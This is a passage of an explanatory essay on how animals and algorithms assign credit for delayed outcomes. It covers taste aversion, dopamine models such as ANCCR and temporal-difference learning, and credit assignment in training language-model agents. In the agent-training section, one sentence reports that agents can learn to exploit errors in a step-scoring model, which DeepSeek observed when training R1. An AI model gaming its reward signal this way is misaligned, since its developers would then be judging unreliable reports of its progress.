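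Miller and Domjan then ran an experiment that these effects could not explain. Each rat experienced a single cue, either a light or the taste of saccharin, just once. Either shock or illness followed, and the next day the rat received the other outcome without the cue, so all of these rats had experienced both outcomes. Four days later, rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it and the saccharin if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings. Competition between cues can't explain this either, because each rat had only one cue.

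Adult rats might have learned from ordinary meals to associate tastes with stomach trouble. Domjan and Gemberling tested this with one-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the cues were the taste of saccharin and the feel of a cardboard surface. Illness made the pups avoid saccharin but not cardboard, and shock made them avoid cardboard but not saccharin. Experience in the womb could conceivably explain this, but an inherited bias is more likely.

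### Illness that comes hours later

Garcia, Ervin and Koelling also reported in 1966 that rats could learn to avoid a taste when the illness came much later. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* describes how the rats drank saccharin and were then injected with apomorphine, which made them ill. They came to avoid saccharin even when the injection came 75 minutes later.

*A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday* (Spector, 2019) describes how James Smith and David Roll extended the delay between drinking and radiation in 1967. Thirsty rats drank saccharin for the first time, for 20 minutes, and received X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours later. A day after the X-rays, they had 48 hours to choose between saccharin and plain water. They avoided saccharin more than rats given the same procedure without radiation, at delays of up to 12 hours, although the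 statistical evidence at 12 hours was marginal. When the experimenters used sugar instead, the longest delay that still produced avoidance was six hours.

Twelve hours is 21,600 times as long as the two-second window that Yagishita found in synapses. Revusky's theory of competing events explains part of the difference. If a rat hardly associates sights and sounds with illness, the ones it meets during the delay can't compete with the taste, and only other tastes can.

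To learn across a delay, an animal needs some way to keep a record of the taste as well as the inherited bias. The newborn pups already had the bias towards connecting taste with illness, but they learned only when the lithium came immediately, not when it came 30 or 90 minutes later. Domjan and colleagues found that young rats become able to learn across long delays at about the same age as they develop other kinds of short-term memory.

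### What the bias does for the bird

The bird at the stream had 105 candidates, five features for each of 21 events. Suppose four of those events were meals or drinks, and the bird connects illness only with the taste and colour of what it swallowed, which leaves eight candidates. Spector notes that animals learn to avoid new foods much more readily than familiar ones. If the water, caterpillars and seeds were all familiar, only the berry's colour and taste remain, and the bird can learn to avoid the berry after one illness.

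A rat in the same position might learn only about the taste. In 1971, Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour, and made them ill half an hour later. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail avoided both, and avoided blue water more strongly. Quail find much of their food by sight, so a bias that includes colour is useful to them.

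The same bias causes errors when the food is harmless. If the bird had caught an infection from its companion, the real cause would be among the 97 candidates it never considered. It would give up good berries and keep feeding next to sick birds. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin produced this kind of mistake by spinning rats on a turntable after they had drunk saccharin. The rats avoided saccharin afterwards, even when the spinning came up to nine hours after the drink.

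People make this mistake too, and knowing the real cause doesn't necessarily correct it. The psychologist Martin Seligman became ill about six hours after eating steak with sauce béarnaise. He knew the cause was stomach flu, but the sauce disgusted him from then on (Seligman, 1980).

Such errors may still be worth making. Suppose that eating a poisonous berry again would reduce the bird's fitness 50 times as much as giving up a harmless one. If $p$ is the probability that the berry was the cause, avoiding it is better when $50p > 1 - p$, or when $p$ is above about 2%.

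### Preparedness and the fear of snakes

In 1970, Seligman proposed that associations vary in *preparedness*, meaning how easily a species has evolved to learn them. Animals learn *prepared* associations after very little experience, *unprepared* ones after more, and *contraprepared* ones only with great difficulty or not at all. A year later he applied the idea to phobias. Cook and Mineka (1989) note that many people fear snakes, spiders and heights, but few fear hammers, guns or electrical outlets, which may be at least as likely to have hurt or frightened them.

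Cook and Mineka tested the idea on rhesus monkeys, which can learn a fear by watching another monkey. They edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to react to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 sessions, monkeys that had watched the snake or crocodile tapes were afraid of those objects, but monkeys that had watched the flower or rabbit tapes were not afraid of flowers or the toy rabbit.

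The advantage of snakes seems to be specific to fear, much as the advantage of taste in Garcia's rats was specific to illness. In a later study by Cook and Mineka, monkeys learned to use videotaped snakes and flowers as signals for food at about the same rate, so greater attention to snakes probably doesn't explain the earlier result.

The evidence from people is weaker. The Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman paired photographs with mild electric shocks and measured people's sweating. After the shocks stopped, people kept responding to pictures of snakes and spiders for longer than to neutral pictures. Preparedness predicts this, but Lovibond and colleagues (1993), in *Resistance to Extinction of Fear-Relevant Stimuli*, examined another explanation, which Domjan also had to exclude in rats. Someone who expects a shock may react more strongly to anything already a little frightening, without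 having learned a special link between snakes and shock.

The effect is also hard to reproduce. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness Theory In Psychology* cites a review by Fredrik Åhs and colleagues in which 22 of 32 experiments did not support the effect. Unlike laboratory monkeys, human adults have also heard stories about snakes all their lives. It is plausible that people inherit a readiness to fear snakes, but the monkey experiments support this much better than the photograph experiments do.

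### Evolving a bias in the laboratory

The animals in all these experiments already had their biases, so researchers had to guess what had produced them. Aimee Dunlap compared such explanations to "Monday morning quarterbacking", according to her university (UMSL, 2014). She and David Stephens had already selected fruit flies for learning in general. In an experiment published in 2014, they tried to make flies evolve a bias towards one kind of cue.

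The flies chose between two places to lay eggs, which differed in colour and odour. They first experienced one combination with bitter quinine, and could then use its colour or its odour to decide which place to avoid. The experimenters controlled how well each cue indicated where eggs would survive. Carter (2016), in *“Prepared learning” in bats*, describes the four treatments:

| Treatment | Colour | Odour |
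|---|---|---|
| 1 | always reliable | half as reliable |
| 2 | half as reliable | always reliable |
| 3 | always reliable | always reliable |
| 4 | unreliable | unreliable |

Because the flies had two places to choose from, a cue that was right half the time was no better than a guess. Ten populations evolved under each treatment for 40 generations. When only odour was reliable, flies evolved to learn more readily about odour and less readily about colour. When only colour was reliable, they became better at learning about colour than about odour.

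This experiment is the most direct evidence that past reliability can produce a learning bias, because the researchers chose the reliabilities and predicted the result from a mathematical model. It does not reproduce everything in Garcia's experiment, because selection involved only one outcome. A fly could benefit as much from noticing odours more in every situation as from linking them specifically with quinine. To select for a crossed bias, an experimenter would need a second outcome that colour predicted better than odour did.

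### One mechanism or several?

Garcia thought that learning about food and illness belonged to a separate system for protecting the gut. Seligman similarly suggested that prepared associations might follow different laws from unprepared ones. The alternative is that all these associations follow the same rule with different settings. For example, we can replace the Rescorla-Wagner rule's $\alpha\beta$ with a separate learning rate $\kappa_{ij}$ for each pair of cue $i$ and outcome $j$:

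$$\Delta V_{ij} = \kappa_{ij}(\lambda_j - \Sigma V_j)$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.9 for taste and illness, one illness gives the taste a strength of 0.9 out of a possible 1. If $\kappa$ is 0.01 for noise and illness, a noise on its own reaches 0.9 only after 230 illnesses. Setting $\kappa$ low for taste and shock and high for noise and shock produces the other half of the crossed result, so Garcia and Koelling's experiment does not by itself require two mechanisms.

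The case for separate mechanisms would be stronger if the associations obeyed different laws. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, concludes that researchers later found many of the seemingly unusual properties of taste aversion in other kinds of conditioning, and that general principles began to explain them. It also acknowledges that some cues are easier to associate with a given outcome than others.

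The results of selection experiments fit a common learning rule with separate settings for different cues. In *Selection for associative learning of color stimuli reveals correlated evolution*, Liefting, Hoedjes and colleagues (2018) bred parasitic wasps for their ability to learn about colours. The wasps' learning about other cues and rewards changed too, as expected if the different kinds of learning share a mechanism. In Dunlap and Stephens's flies, however, learning about colour and learning about odour could evolve in different directions.

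Long delays are harder to explain by changing only a learning rule's settings. An eligibility trace for tastes that lost half its strength every three hours would still have 25% left after six hours and about 6% after 12. In a model, this requires changing only one number, but a brain needs something that can store the trace for hours instead of seconds. Learning to avoid a taste that was followed by illness hours later may therefore use the same rule for correcting predictions but a different kind of memory.

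### When the bias does not fit

A bias makes learning faster where it matches the world, at the price of slower or false learning elsewhere. Suppose that an unbiased animal makes 10 mistakes before it finds the right cue. A biased one makes 1 mistake if its bias fits and 50 if it doesn't. If the bias fits in a fraction $f$ of cases, it reduces the average number of mistakes when

$$f + 50(1-f) < 10$$

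This requires $f$ to be above about 0.82. If a wrong bias led to only 15 mistakes instead of 50, the bias would help on average as long as it fitted more than about 36% of the time.

The flower-feeding bat *Glossophaga soricina* can learn the location of food in a single trial, which makes sense because flowers stay where they are, but it is slow to learn which shape marks food. Carter describes an experiment in which food was always behind one of two very different shapes, and the shapes swapped sides. The bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time, because they kept choosing by location. In a new room, they had to learn the shapes again.

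Natterer's bat, which catches insects, has almost the opposite bias. One of these bats accidentally slid into a round white bowl of mealworms. It came back repeatedly, including after the experimenter, Björn Siemers, moved the bowl. When he put out the round bowl empty, next to a square bowl of about 250 live mealworms, the bat attacked the round bowl 20 times and the square one twice.

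## Working backwards from a reward to its cause

Inherited biases reduce the number of possible causes an animal has to consider, but they rarely leave just one. In temporal-difference learning, the animal narrows down the rest by predicting future reward and correcting its estimates after every event. It could instead wait until something important happens, then search its memory for events that preceded it more often than chance would explain. A bird that learns this way updates nothing when it eats a berry in the morning, and searches its memory for the cause when it falls ill in the afternoon.

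Looking back can save work, because rewards and punishments are far rarer than the events a bird notices. But the bird has to remember those events until an outcome arrives.

The two directions can also give very different answers. Suppose a bird eats red berries 30 times in a year and falls ill three times, always after eating them. The berries came before 100% of its illnesses, but only 10% of its berry meals were followed by illness. The bird needs the second figure, which looks forward, to decide whether to eat the berries.

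### From a backward association to a prediction

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a model that learns the backward association and calculates the forward one from it. They called it ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". It works in five steps:

1. Every event leaves an eligibility trace, which fades with time.
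2. When a reward arrives, the learner checks how strong each cue's trace is at that moment. It subtracts the cue's average trace over all moments. The result is the backward contingency $B$, which is positive if the cue tends to come before rewards.
3. The learner converts $B$ into a forward contingency $F$, using how common rewards and cues are.
4. It combines the two into a net contingency $N$, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.
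5. It subtracts whatever other cues already explain, and scales the result by how much the reward is worth.

If we simplify the traces to probabilities, steps 2 to 4 are

$$B = P(c \mid r) - P(c), \qquad F = B\,\frac{P(r)}{P(c)}, \qquad N = wF + (1-w)B$$

Here $P(c \mid r)$ is the share of rewards that the cue preceded, and $P(c)$ and $P(r)$ are the overall frequencies of the cue and the reward. The conversion uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability.

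Suppose we divide a training session into 1,000 moments. A tone sounds in 40 of them, and water follows 20 of the tones and comes at no other time. The tone precedes every reward, so $B$ is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and $F$ is 0.96 × 0.02/0.04 = 0.48. Counting forward gives the same $F$, because water follows half of the tones and comes in 2% of all moments, and 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48.

The result of step 5 also determines whether the learner should look for the causes of an event. Food is worth explaining from the start. Once a light has a strong enough link to food, the light becomes worth explaining too, and the learner starts looking for what comes before it. This lets the model learn chains, such as a click that predicts a light that predicts food. In ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining, whereas in temporal-difference learning it signals a prediction error.

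The model also needs a rule for how long traces last. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) proposes that traces last longer where events are rarer. The researchers used this rule to predict when dopamine would climb steadily towards a reward, which it does in only some experiments. Mice heard a tone for eight seconds and got sugar water a second after it ended. Dopamine climbed only if the tone's pitch kept changing as the reward approached and the gap between trials averaged 8 seconds instead of 55. When the experimenters changed the gap, the climb appeared or disappeared within a day. This confirmed the prediction, but the evidence about traces is indirect because the experiment did not measure them.

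### Where the two theories disagree about dopamine

In simulations, ANCCR reproduces many results that had supported the prediction-error theory, including blocking and the dip in dopamine when an expected reward does not arrive. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories made different predictions.

In one test, eight mice with no experience of laboratory tasks got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. A prediction error should have been largest at first and shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sugar water in that place. ANCCR predicts the growth because a mouse that has had no sugar water has no traces of it yet.

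Another test used a tone that the mice had learned to associate with sugar water. When the sugar water stopped coming, the mice soon stopped licking when they heard the tone, but the tone still raised their dopamine long afterwards. This fits a backward association, which changes only when a reward arrives. In the reverse test, sugar water still followed every tone, but the mice also got unannounced drops in between. The tone still predicted sugar water perfectly, but many rewards now came without it, and the dopamine response to the tone fell faster than when there were no rewards at all.

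The mice also showed no sign of the gradual shift in dopamine from reward to cue that Amo and colleagues reported in the same year. In the last test, one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar water. The researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Temporal-difference learning predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but all of them learned the task, and their dopamine eventually rose at the first cue.

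How much these results count against prediction errors depends on what a mouse treats as a separate situation. The predictions came from common versions of temporal-difference learning, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every version.

### Rewards that come less often teach more

In 2000, the psychologists Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon argued that the speed of learning depends on the ratio of two intervals, the delay from cue to reward ($T$) and the average time between rewards ($C$). The number of rewards an animal needs before it responds to the cue is roughly proportional to $T/C$. Doubling the time between rewards should therefore halve the number needed, while doubling both intervals should leave it unchanged. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* similarly compares the rate of food during a tone with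 the overall rate in the chamber. A tone that is always followed by food within ten seconds is very informative if food comes once an hour, but much less so if it comes every 20 seconds.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Dennis Burke and colleagues tested how the time between rewards affects learning. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got a drop of sugar water a second after it ended. Only the wait before the next tone differed between groups. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned once it began to lick in response to the tone, before the sugar water came. The last column is the number of pairings of tone and sugar water multiplied by the average time between rewards.

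| Average wait | Pairings per day | Pairings needed | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 176 | 100 minutes |
| 1 minute | 50 | 94 | 101 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 16.7 | 85 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 8.8 | 89 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the wait between rewards was anywhere from 30 seconds to ten minutes, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training to learn. Mice with a one-minute wait had ten times as many pairings in that time as mice with a ten-minute wait, but learned no sooner. Dopamine likewise began to rise at the tone after 36 pairings with the one-minute wait and 3.6 with the ten-minute wait. The rule did not hold for a one-hour wait, where it predicted learning after 1.3 pairings. In a separate experiment with electric shocks, mice that had three times as long between shocks needed a third as many to learn.

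Several control groups ruled out simpler explanations. Mice that had only six pairings a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per pairing as those that had 50. Spending another 55 minutes in the apparatus afterwards made no difference, so the long-wait mice had not learned faster just because they had more time there without reward. Playing other tones during a ten-minute wait did not slow learning, and drops of chocolate milk slowed it only slightly. The speed of learning per pairing depended mainly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

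When only half of the tones brought sugar water, mice with a one-minute wait learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number. Gallistel and Gibbon's ratio predicts no change, because leaving out every other reward doubles both the time between rewards and the time spent hearing the tone per reward. Burke and colleagues kept the delay from tone to sugar water the same, so they did not test whether that delay affects learning as the ratio predicts.

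ANCCR explains why the time between rewards should matter. To convert a backward association into a prediction, the learner combines it with the overall frequencies of cues and rewards, and the result makes sense only if both come from the same stretch of the past. The learner can update the frequencies continuously, but it updates the backward association only when a reward arrives. If rewards come at intervals of $I$ and each changes the association by a fraction $\alpha$, the association changes at a rate of $\alpha/I$. For this to match the constant rate $k$ at which the frequencies change, we need

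$$\alpha = kI$$

A reward that comes a tenth as often must therefore have ten times the effect. A simulation of temporal-difference learning with the same rule added by hand fitted the mice's behaviour fairly well. But temporal-difference learning itself gives no reason to add the rule, since it updates its predictions at every moment.

### The reply from prediction-error theorists

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) found a result that ANCCR did not predict. They first taught mice that odour A brought water 75% of the time. Other trials had no odour and no water. They then added water to 75% of these blank trials, without warning for some mice and after a new odour, C, for others.

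The mice that got unannounced water licked less at odour A than before, and their dopamine response to it shrank. The mice whose extra water followed odour C kept licking at odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell only a little. Odour A now came before half of the rewards in both groups, so the backward association was the same and ANCCR predicted the same decline. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the difference.

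Temporal-difference learning could explain this once the model included the time between trials as a situation with its own value. If water can arrive at any moment without warning, waiting becomes valuable. If odour A raises value from 0.1 to 0.7, the error is 0.6, ignoring discounting. If unannounced water then raises the value of waiting to 0.3, the error at odour A falls to 0.4, although odour A is as good a sign of water as before. When odour C announces the extra water, waiting gains less value because the water still comes only after an odour and a delay. Qian and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks to reduce prediction errors, without specifying which situations to distinguish. The networks came to represent the time between trials in a similar way.

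Subtracting the value of the present moment also amounts to asking what would have happened without the cue. The same is true of actions. Computer scientists define the *advantage* of an action $a$ in a situation $s$ as

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking the action and $V(s)$ is the expected reward before choosing. The average prediction error after an action equals its advantage. Where the learner can observe everything relevant, Qian and colleagues argue, this is also a standard measure of the action's causal effect. A forward learner can then measure causes without looking back.

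Their explanation also has a gap. Odour A still brought water 75% of the time, so its value did not change. If value controls licking, the mice that got unannounced water should have licked at odour A as much as before, but they licked less. Qian and colleagues suggest the dopamine response may partly drive licking. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) supports this, finding that licking in such experiments varied with dopamine and not with value.

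*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) defends ANCCR by arguing that mice generalise between odours. If every drop of water follows one odour or another, a mouse may keep a general association between odours and water, which protects its response to odour A. Water that arrives without an odour weakens this general association as well. This explanation is plausible, and Qian's mice did learn about odour C unusually fast, but it was added to ANCCR after the result was known.

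The new experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. Mice learned that tones A and B were each followed by sugar water half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar water, until they stopped licking in response to it. A second group also heard tone A without sugar water, but on other trials they heard tone B, which still brought sugar water. After tone B had also gone unrewarded for a while, both tones brought sugar water again. The first group started licking in response to tone A again within a few trials, so they had kept the memory. In the second group, 40% never relearned, and the rest took as long as they had the first time. According to ANCCR, each reward that came without tone A had weakened the backward association between the reward and tone A.

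A third group heard tone A without reward for five days, then spent days hearing only tone B, with reward. These mice were also slow to relearn tone A. Theories of hidden causes, which also explain why extinguished fear returns, predict instead that the original memory of tone A should have been protected by then, because the mice had already concluded that the situation had changed. In other mice, the researchers suppressed dopamine when tone B was rewarded, and the memory of tone A survived.

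Each theory has needed extra assumptions to explain at least one result. Burke's intervals and the loss of the memory of tone A are the hardest findings to explain with existing prediction-error models, while Qian's experiment is the hardest to explain with ANCCR in its original form. Most of the evidence for ANCCR comes from the laboratory that proposed it, so it would be especially useful for another laboratory to repeat the interval experiment. An animal could also use both methods, predicting forward over seconds and looking back for a cause when an outcome is rare or late.

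### Linking an outcome to the choice that caused it

An animal can know that a cue usually precedes a reward without knowing which of its choices earned a particular reward. In 2010, Mark Walton and colleagues studied this in monkeys with damage to the *lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, a region just above the eyes. The monkeys chose among three pictures whose chances of bringing food changed over time. A healthy monkey that had chosen picture A many times, then tried B and got food, became more likely to choose B. A monkey with the damage often became more likely to return to A. It credited the food to the picture it had mostly been choosing around that time, even though its choices on neighbouring trials had nothing to do with the food.

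The monkeys with damage could still do well when the best picture stayed the same, because they had mostly been choosing that picture, but they did badly when they needed to switch. In 2013, Peter Rudebeck and colleagues found that monkeys could still adjust to reversed rewards after a toxin had killed cells in the orbitofrontal cortex but spared the fibres passing through it. Some of the problems after surgical removal may therefore come from cutting connections between other regions.

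In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2024) looked for the memory of a choice in the brains of 20 people. The participants chose between two abstract shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. In one condition, they saw the result of a choice after a short delay. In the other, they saw it only after making the next choice, so they had to remember the earlier choice.

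Participants' later choices showed that they mostly credited the right shape in both conditions. The researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity which shape a person had chosen. In the simpler condition, it could identify the choice from activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus when the result appeared. In the other condition, the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, held information about the choice whose result had not yet appeared. The more clearly the program could identify this pending choice from the frontal pole, the more clearly it could identify the same choice from the other two regions when its result appeared.

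This suggests that the brain could credit a distant cause by storing the choice and reactivating it when the outcome comes, so that the two are active together. But the link between the regions is a correlation, and the program could not reliably read the earlier choice from the orbitofrontal cortex or hippocampus across all trials of the harder condition. A reviewer of Witkowski and colleagues also pointed out that the experimenters had told the participants which choice caused each result. Walton's monkeys had to work that out themselves, which may be one reason the participants made so few errors like the monkeys'.

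### Replaying the path to a reward

The hippocampus can also reactivate a whole sequence. As a rat runs along a track, different hippocampal cells become active at different places. When the rat pauses, the same cells often fire again in a burst lasting a fraction of a second, either in the order of the run or in reverse. These bursts are called *replay*.

In 2016, Ellen Ambrose, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster tested whether replay depends on reward. Rats ran back and forth on a track with a reward at each end, and the experimenters changed the amount at one end. Reverse replay at that end became more frequent when the reward increased and less frequent when it decreased. Forward replay did not change in this way.

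Replaying events in reverse order is especially useful for spreading value. In the earlier example with four situations, the first gained no value until the fourth run, when it reached 0.0625. If the animal replays its first run in reverse, starting from the 0.5 that situation 4 has just gained, situation 3 gains 0.25, situation 2 gains 0.125 and situation 1 gains 0.0625. One run and one replay give situation 1 as much value as four runs without replay. Because replay is fast, it could also fit events from a minute ago into the two seconds or so that a synapse's own trace lasts.

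The experiment shows that reward affects reverse replay, but it doesn't show that rats learn from the replay. Replay might also explain why mice learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer, if a longer wait leaves time to replay each one more often. Burke and colleagues doubt this, because learning was no slower when the wait was filled with other tones, which might have competed for replay. They accept that a brain could carry out something like ANCCR by preferentially replaying rewarded events.

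### Moving the reward back to its cause

Computer scientists have developed backward methods of their own. Two that appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2019 still illustrate the main ideas.

Jose Arjona-Medina, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues called theirs RUDDER. A neural network with a memory reads a finished attempt at a task step by step and learns to predict the total reward that the attempt will bring. If $g_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, the method gives that step a new reward of

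$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

This is called *return redistribution*. Suppose an agent must pick up a key, wander through many rooms and open a door for a reward of 1. The network predicts a return of 0.1 before the agent has the key, 0.8 while the agent carries it through the rooms, and 1 when the door opens. Picking up the key therefore earns 0.7, wandering earns nothing and opening the door earns 0.2. Together with the initial 0.1, these add up to the original reward. The agent can now learn to pick up the key almost as if the reward came immediately.

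The formula resembles a temporal-difference error, but the network learns its predictions from the final result of the whole sequence, so value doesn't have to move back through every room. In artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference methods.

*Hindsight credit assignment*, by Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues, asks how much more likely an action looks once we know what happened later. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $h_k(a \mid s, s_k)$ be the probability that it took this action, given that it reached situation $s_k$ after $k$ steps. The value of the action is then

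$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E\left[\sum_{k \geq 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, r_k\right]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps later and $E$ averages over everything the agent might do from $s$.

Suppose a bird eats red berries on 20% of its visits to the stream, but on 80% of the visits followed by illness. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so illness is four times as likely after red berries as after an average visit. If the bird drinks on 90% of all visits and on 90% of those followed by illness, the ratio is 1, so drinking made no difference to the chance of illness. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the action given the outcome, divided by the action's overall probability, equals the probability of the outcome given the action, divided by the outcome's overall probability. This method, like ANCCR, can therefore use how often an action preceded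 an outcome to calculate how much more likely the outcome is after that action.

### What a backward search needs

A learner can look back only at what it has stored. If the bird didn't notice the berry's colour, searching its memory won't teach it to avoid red berries. A learner can't store everything, so it has to choose what to store before it knows what will matter. Inherited biases and learned attention can help it choose.

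The learner also needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. ANCCR uses the cue's average frequency, RUDDER uses the prediction before the step, and hindsight credit assignment uses how often the agent takes the action anyway. All of these estimates can mislead. If red berries grow only beside a polluted stream and the bird always drinks when it eats them, the berries and the water will come before its illnesses equally often. Even with a better memory, the bird would have to eat without drinking, drink without eating, or already know something about berries or streams to tell which one made it ill.

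### Training language-model agents

A program can often meet both needs more easily than an animal can. A *language-model agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching a website, clicking on items and buying one. Developers often train such agents with a single reward at the end of each attempt. The computer keeps an exact record of each attempt, and the agent can attempt the same task many times.

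A common method, *group relative policy optimization*, uses these repeated attempts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to train its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, every step in that attempt gets the same credit:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each step of the successful attempts gets a credit of about 1.73, and each step of the failures gets about −0.58. A pointless click in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one. The errors partly cancel out over enough attempts, but long tasks have more pointless steps and each attempt takes longer. Giving every step in an attempt the same credit is close to the equal division that Minsky considered too weak for difficult problems.

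Lang Feng and colleagues (2025) refined the method by searching the records for situations that several attempts had reached, such as the same page of search results. If three of four attempts that clicked on one item succeeded, and only one of four that clicked on another, the first click deserves more credit. This comparison estimates what a different choice would have led to, without requiring extra attempts. It raised success by more than 12% on simulated household tasks and more than 9% on a simulated shopping site. But it works only if attempts pass through the same situations, which becomes less likely as tasks become more varied.

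Another 2025 method, by Hanlin Wang and colleagues, uses much the same idea as RUDDER. A separate model learns to estimate how much progress each step made, so that the estimates add up to the final result. The agent then learns from these smaller rewards. On average, the method succeeded 2.5% more often than the best earlier method on tests that included shopping and household tasks. However, the agent may learn to exploit mistakes in such estimates. DeepSeek reported this problem when it tried using a model to judge each step of R1's reasoning.

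The most direct way to find out what a step contributed is to go back and try again. In 2024, Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues did this with language models solving mathematics problems, restarting a solution from points along the way and having the model finish it several times from each. If three of ten continuations succeed from just before a step and eight of ten from just after it, the step gets a credit of 0.5, the difference between the two success rates. This method takes a lot of computation, and the computer must be able to restore the earlier situation exactly. That is easy with a half-written solution but impossible once an agent has emailed a customer.

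## Whether consciousness evolved to solve this learning problem

A program can trace a reward to its cause by storing, replaying or restarting its attempts, and we can describe all these methods without mentioning feelings. But the bird at the stream probably feels ill in the afternoon. Several researchers think that such feelings help animals learn, and that this is at least part of why consciousness evolved.

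Consciousness here means having any experience at all. Birch (2019), in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, gives the example of a dog chasing a ball across a field. It feels like something to be the dog, but not the ball. An animal can be conscious without language or thoughts about itself.

### Unlimited associative learning

The neuroscientist Simona Ginsburg and the biologist Eva Jablonka argue that one kind of learning is good evidence of consciousness. They call it *unlimited associative learning*, because it makes far more associations possible than any animal could form in a lifetime. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define it by five abilities:

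- learning about compound cues, such as a black-and-yellow pattern together with a buzz and a smell
- learning about new cues, which trigger no reflex and have no earlier link to reward or punishment
- second-order conditioning, so that one learned cue can give value to another
- trace conditioning, or learning across an empty interval
- quickly changing the value of a cue or action when its consequences change.

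Their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers who disagree about what consciousness is can still agree that certain capacities are together enough to make a living animal conscious. The animal combines features into objects, attends to some things and ignores others, represents the world and its own body, holds information over time, evaluates things, acts, distinguishes itself from its surroundings, and shares information widely within its brain.
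2. A living animal needs all of these capacities for unlimited associative learning.
3. Any living animal capable of such learning is therefore conscious.
4. Most vertebrates and some invertebrates seem capable of it, which suggests that consciousness is at least as old as the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago.

The second step is plausible for each ability taken separately. An animal that learns about a compound cue has to combine the cue's features, and one that learns across a gap has to hold information over time. To learn what its actions lead to, an animal has to distinguish the effects of its movements from events it didn't cause.

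Some theorists reject the first step because they hold a *higher-order* theory, on which a mental state is conscious only if the animal also represents that state. The list does not include this requirement. Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has given convincing evidence for it. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, thinks the problem is wider, because trace conditioning is clearly evidence of consciousness on only a few theories.

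The five abilities may not always occur together either. Birch and colleagues predict that an animal with one of them is more likely to have the others. But the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can learn across gaps of seconds, although Ginsburg and Jablonka doubt that worms of its kind have all five abilities. Pond snails can do both trace and second-order conditioning with tastes. Such exceptions are compatible with the prediction, which allows for an imperfect correlation, but they make any one ability weak evidence for the other four.

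### Marker, function and cause

If unlimited associative learning is a *marker* of consciousness, finding it in an animal is evidence that the animal is conscious. It doesn't follow that consciousness has the *function* of making such learning possible, or that the benefits of learning *caused* consciousness to evolve. Fitch, Allen and Roskies use feathers to explain different meanings of "function" in *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, and the same example shows how a marker, a function and an evolutionary cause can differ. Feathers are a marker of birds among living animals, and one of their functions in flying birds is flight. But feathers are older than powered flight, so flight can't be why they first evolved.

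Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, claim that this kind of learning is a marker of consciousness. They also claim that selection for better learning caused a new kind of brain organisation to evolve, and that minimal consciousness consists of the activity of a brain organised in this way. On their view, some advantages of the learning, such as telling complex patterns apart and changing priorities as needs change, are therefore also functions of consciousness.

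Someone could accept unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness and reject the other two claims. Even if feeling were a useless side effect of the brain organisation that produces this learning, the learning would still be a reliable sign of feeling.

The distinction also helps to answer some apparent counterexamples. A newborn baby can feel hungry before it has learned enough to show unlimited associative learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that the baby was born with a brain that evolved for such learning, and that the activity of this brain is enough for consciousness. They also accept that people feel a knee-jerk reflex even though it would work without being felt, and that experts can follow rules automatically after learning them consciously.

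### Broadcasting what the body did

The biologist Tecumseh Fitch starts from the problem of which parts of the brain should change after a success or failure. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At any moment, many circuits in a brain are working out different actions, but the animal has only one body and carries out only one of them.
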